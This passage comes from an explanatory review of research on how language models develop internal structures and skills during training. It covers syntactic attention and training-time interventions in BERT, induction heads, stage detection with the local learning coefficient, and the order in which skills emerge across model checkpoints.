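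where f is the quantity of interest and Δ is a fixed number of steps. This finds the sharpest upward bend in the curve. Because it requires the rest of the curve, it can show which change came first only in hindsight.

Intrinsic dimension, a mechanism-agnostic estimate of how many dimensions a model's activations occupy, fell for most of training but rose roughly between the jump in attention structure and the improvement in grammar. This measure alone would have shown that the period was unusual, but not that it was connected with syntax.

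To test whether the structure matters, the team added a term to the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j),

where L_MLM is the ordinary loss, and γ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically connected words. A positive λ penalises attention between such words and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the team trained each model further.

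| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the sharp improvement on BLiMP and left the model less accurate. The suppressed model still scored 0.67, while guessing would score 0.50. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for developing grammatical abilities is therefore too strong for BLiMP as a whole. They themselves write that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

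Encouraging the structure did not improve BLiMP and made the loss much worse, so a higher attachment score doesn't always mean a better model. Brief suppression slightly reduced the loss, but this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Lifting the penalty at around step 6,000, when models with suppressed structure began to rely on some other strategy, gave the worst results.

### Why the interventions matter

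Before researchers intervened in training, the evidence for induction heads looked much like the evidence for syntactic attention. In both cases, an internal structure appeared abruptly, and the ability it was supposed to explain improved at the same time or soon afterwards. The original curves could not have shown that few-shot learning would survive when researchers suppressed induction heads during training, while grammatical ability would suffer when they suppressed syntactic attention.

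Comparing finished models would not have settled the question either, because Chen and colleagues found no correlation across BERT seeds between the attachment score and the models' abilities. They also warn that ablating a finished network can mislead, since the rest of the network may have adapted to a component that was never needed for learning.

An intervention during training can also change more than its target. The penalty on syntactic attention makes it harder for a model to use the words most relevant to a hidden token, for grammar or for anything else. Penalising attention between randomly chosen pairs of words would help show how much of the damage comes from this general restriction. HAPAX includes a similar control that excludes random tokens, which makes its result easier to interpret.

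### Dividing training into stages with the LLC

Researchers can measure induction heads and syntactic attention only if they already know to look for them. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland and colleagues instead tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a small two-layer attention-only language model during training. The LLC estimates how much room the weights have to move before the loss rises. The researchers placed boundaries between training stages where the LLC curve levelled off.

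The resulting stages followed a sensible order. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow which, then longer common phrases. Next it formed previous-token heads, and then induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads.

Hoogland and colleagues could place the stage boundaries without knowing about these mechanisms, but they needed that knowledge to interpret the stages. The LLC is a single number for the whole network, so a change in it doesn't indicate which component changed. To interpret the stages, they compared the model's predictions with simple token statistics and scored its heads for previous-token attention and prefix matching. Without the head scores, they would have known when to examine the model, but not that it was forming an induction circuit.

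This approach may be harder to use on larger models, where many skills develop at once. A single curve might show no clear boundary between these skills, as in the experiments with overlapping transitions.

According to Şahin and colleagues, Wang and Murfet (2026) later sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a model with 3 million parameters by raising or lowering the weight of selected tokens during training.

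### The order in which skills appear

Another approach is to test public checkpoints on many skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 91 tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simpler operations, such as translating a word and then writing it in capital letters. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and came from four families trained on different data. The paper's text counts nine models, but its main comparison covers ten. The team tested about 20 checkpoints per model, taken from at most the first trillion tokens of training.

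A skill counts as having emerged when a model's accuracy on it first passes a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' orders of emergence averaged 0.81 across 45 model pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying emerged first, and multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning emerged late. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its components. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three.

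The agreement depends on how one defines the threshold. The next table gives results for a separate comparison of 36 pairs.

| Definition of emergence | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 |

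Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds can count a skill as emerged even if the model never really learns it. For example, if a weak model's accuracy on a task never exceeds 10%, the task "emerges" at 5%.

Liu and colleagues place every task that never reaches the threshold in a tie for last, which may also raise the correlation. As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose there are 90 tasks and two models fail to learn the same 45. Even if the models learn the other 45 in unrelated orders, the rank correlation is about 0.86, because the same tasks tie for last in both rankings. If the models share only 12 unlearned tasks, the correlation is still about 0.35. A relative threshold removes most of these ties, since any task with some correct answers reaches half of its own maximum at some point.

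The high correlations therefore partly reflect agreement about which tasks the models learned at all. The paper doesn't give the number of ties for each pair, so we can't calculate the size of this effect. Comparing only the tasks that both models learned would show how consistent the order itself is.

### Predicting the curve of an untested skill

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how a model's accuracy on a composite task changed during training without using its scores on that task. They represented each task by a vector of the model's activations, taken either from selected attention heads or from a whole layer. They then predicted the task's accuracy curve from the curves of the other tasks, using regression based on how similar the tasks' vectors were.

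Across nine models and 26 held-out composite tasks, the average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. This suggests that tasks with similar internal representations tend to develop in similar ways. The vectors are mechanism-agnostic.

However, the paper calculates R² as a squared correlation, which measures whether two curves have the same shape but ignores differences in level. A prediction that was always half the true accuracy would score a perfect 1. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to make the predictions for the largest model, R² rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error in accuracy also rose, from about 10 to 24 percentage points. Most of the curves also rise during training, so even the average curve of the other tasks could correlate well with the missing one.

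The method predicts a task's accuracy at a given step from the other tasks' accuracies at that same step, so it doesn't forecast future training. It also calculates each task's vector only from prompts that the model answers correctly, so some version of the model must already be able to do the task. The method could reduce the number of evaluations researchers need to reconstruct a training run, but they can't yet use it to tell that a new skill is about to appear.

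Ge and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, follow a model's internal features instead of its test scores. They use sparse dictionary learning, which breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers using this technique don't need to choose a circuit in advance, but they still have to work out what each feature represents and whether the model uses it. Liu and colleagues also cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who released 50 additional training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, and found consistent learning phases across seeds and sizes. With these runs, researchers could choose a measure and its threshold on some seeds and test them on others, which a single public run doesn't allow.
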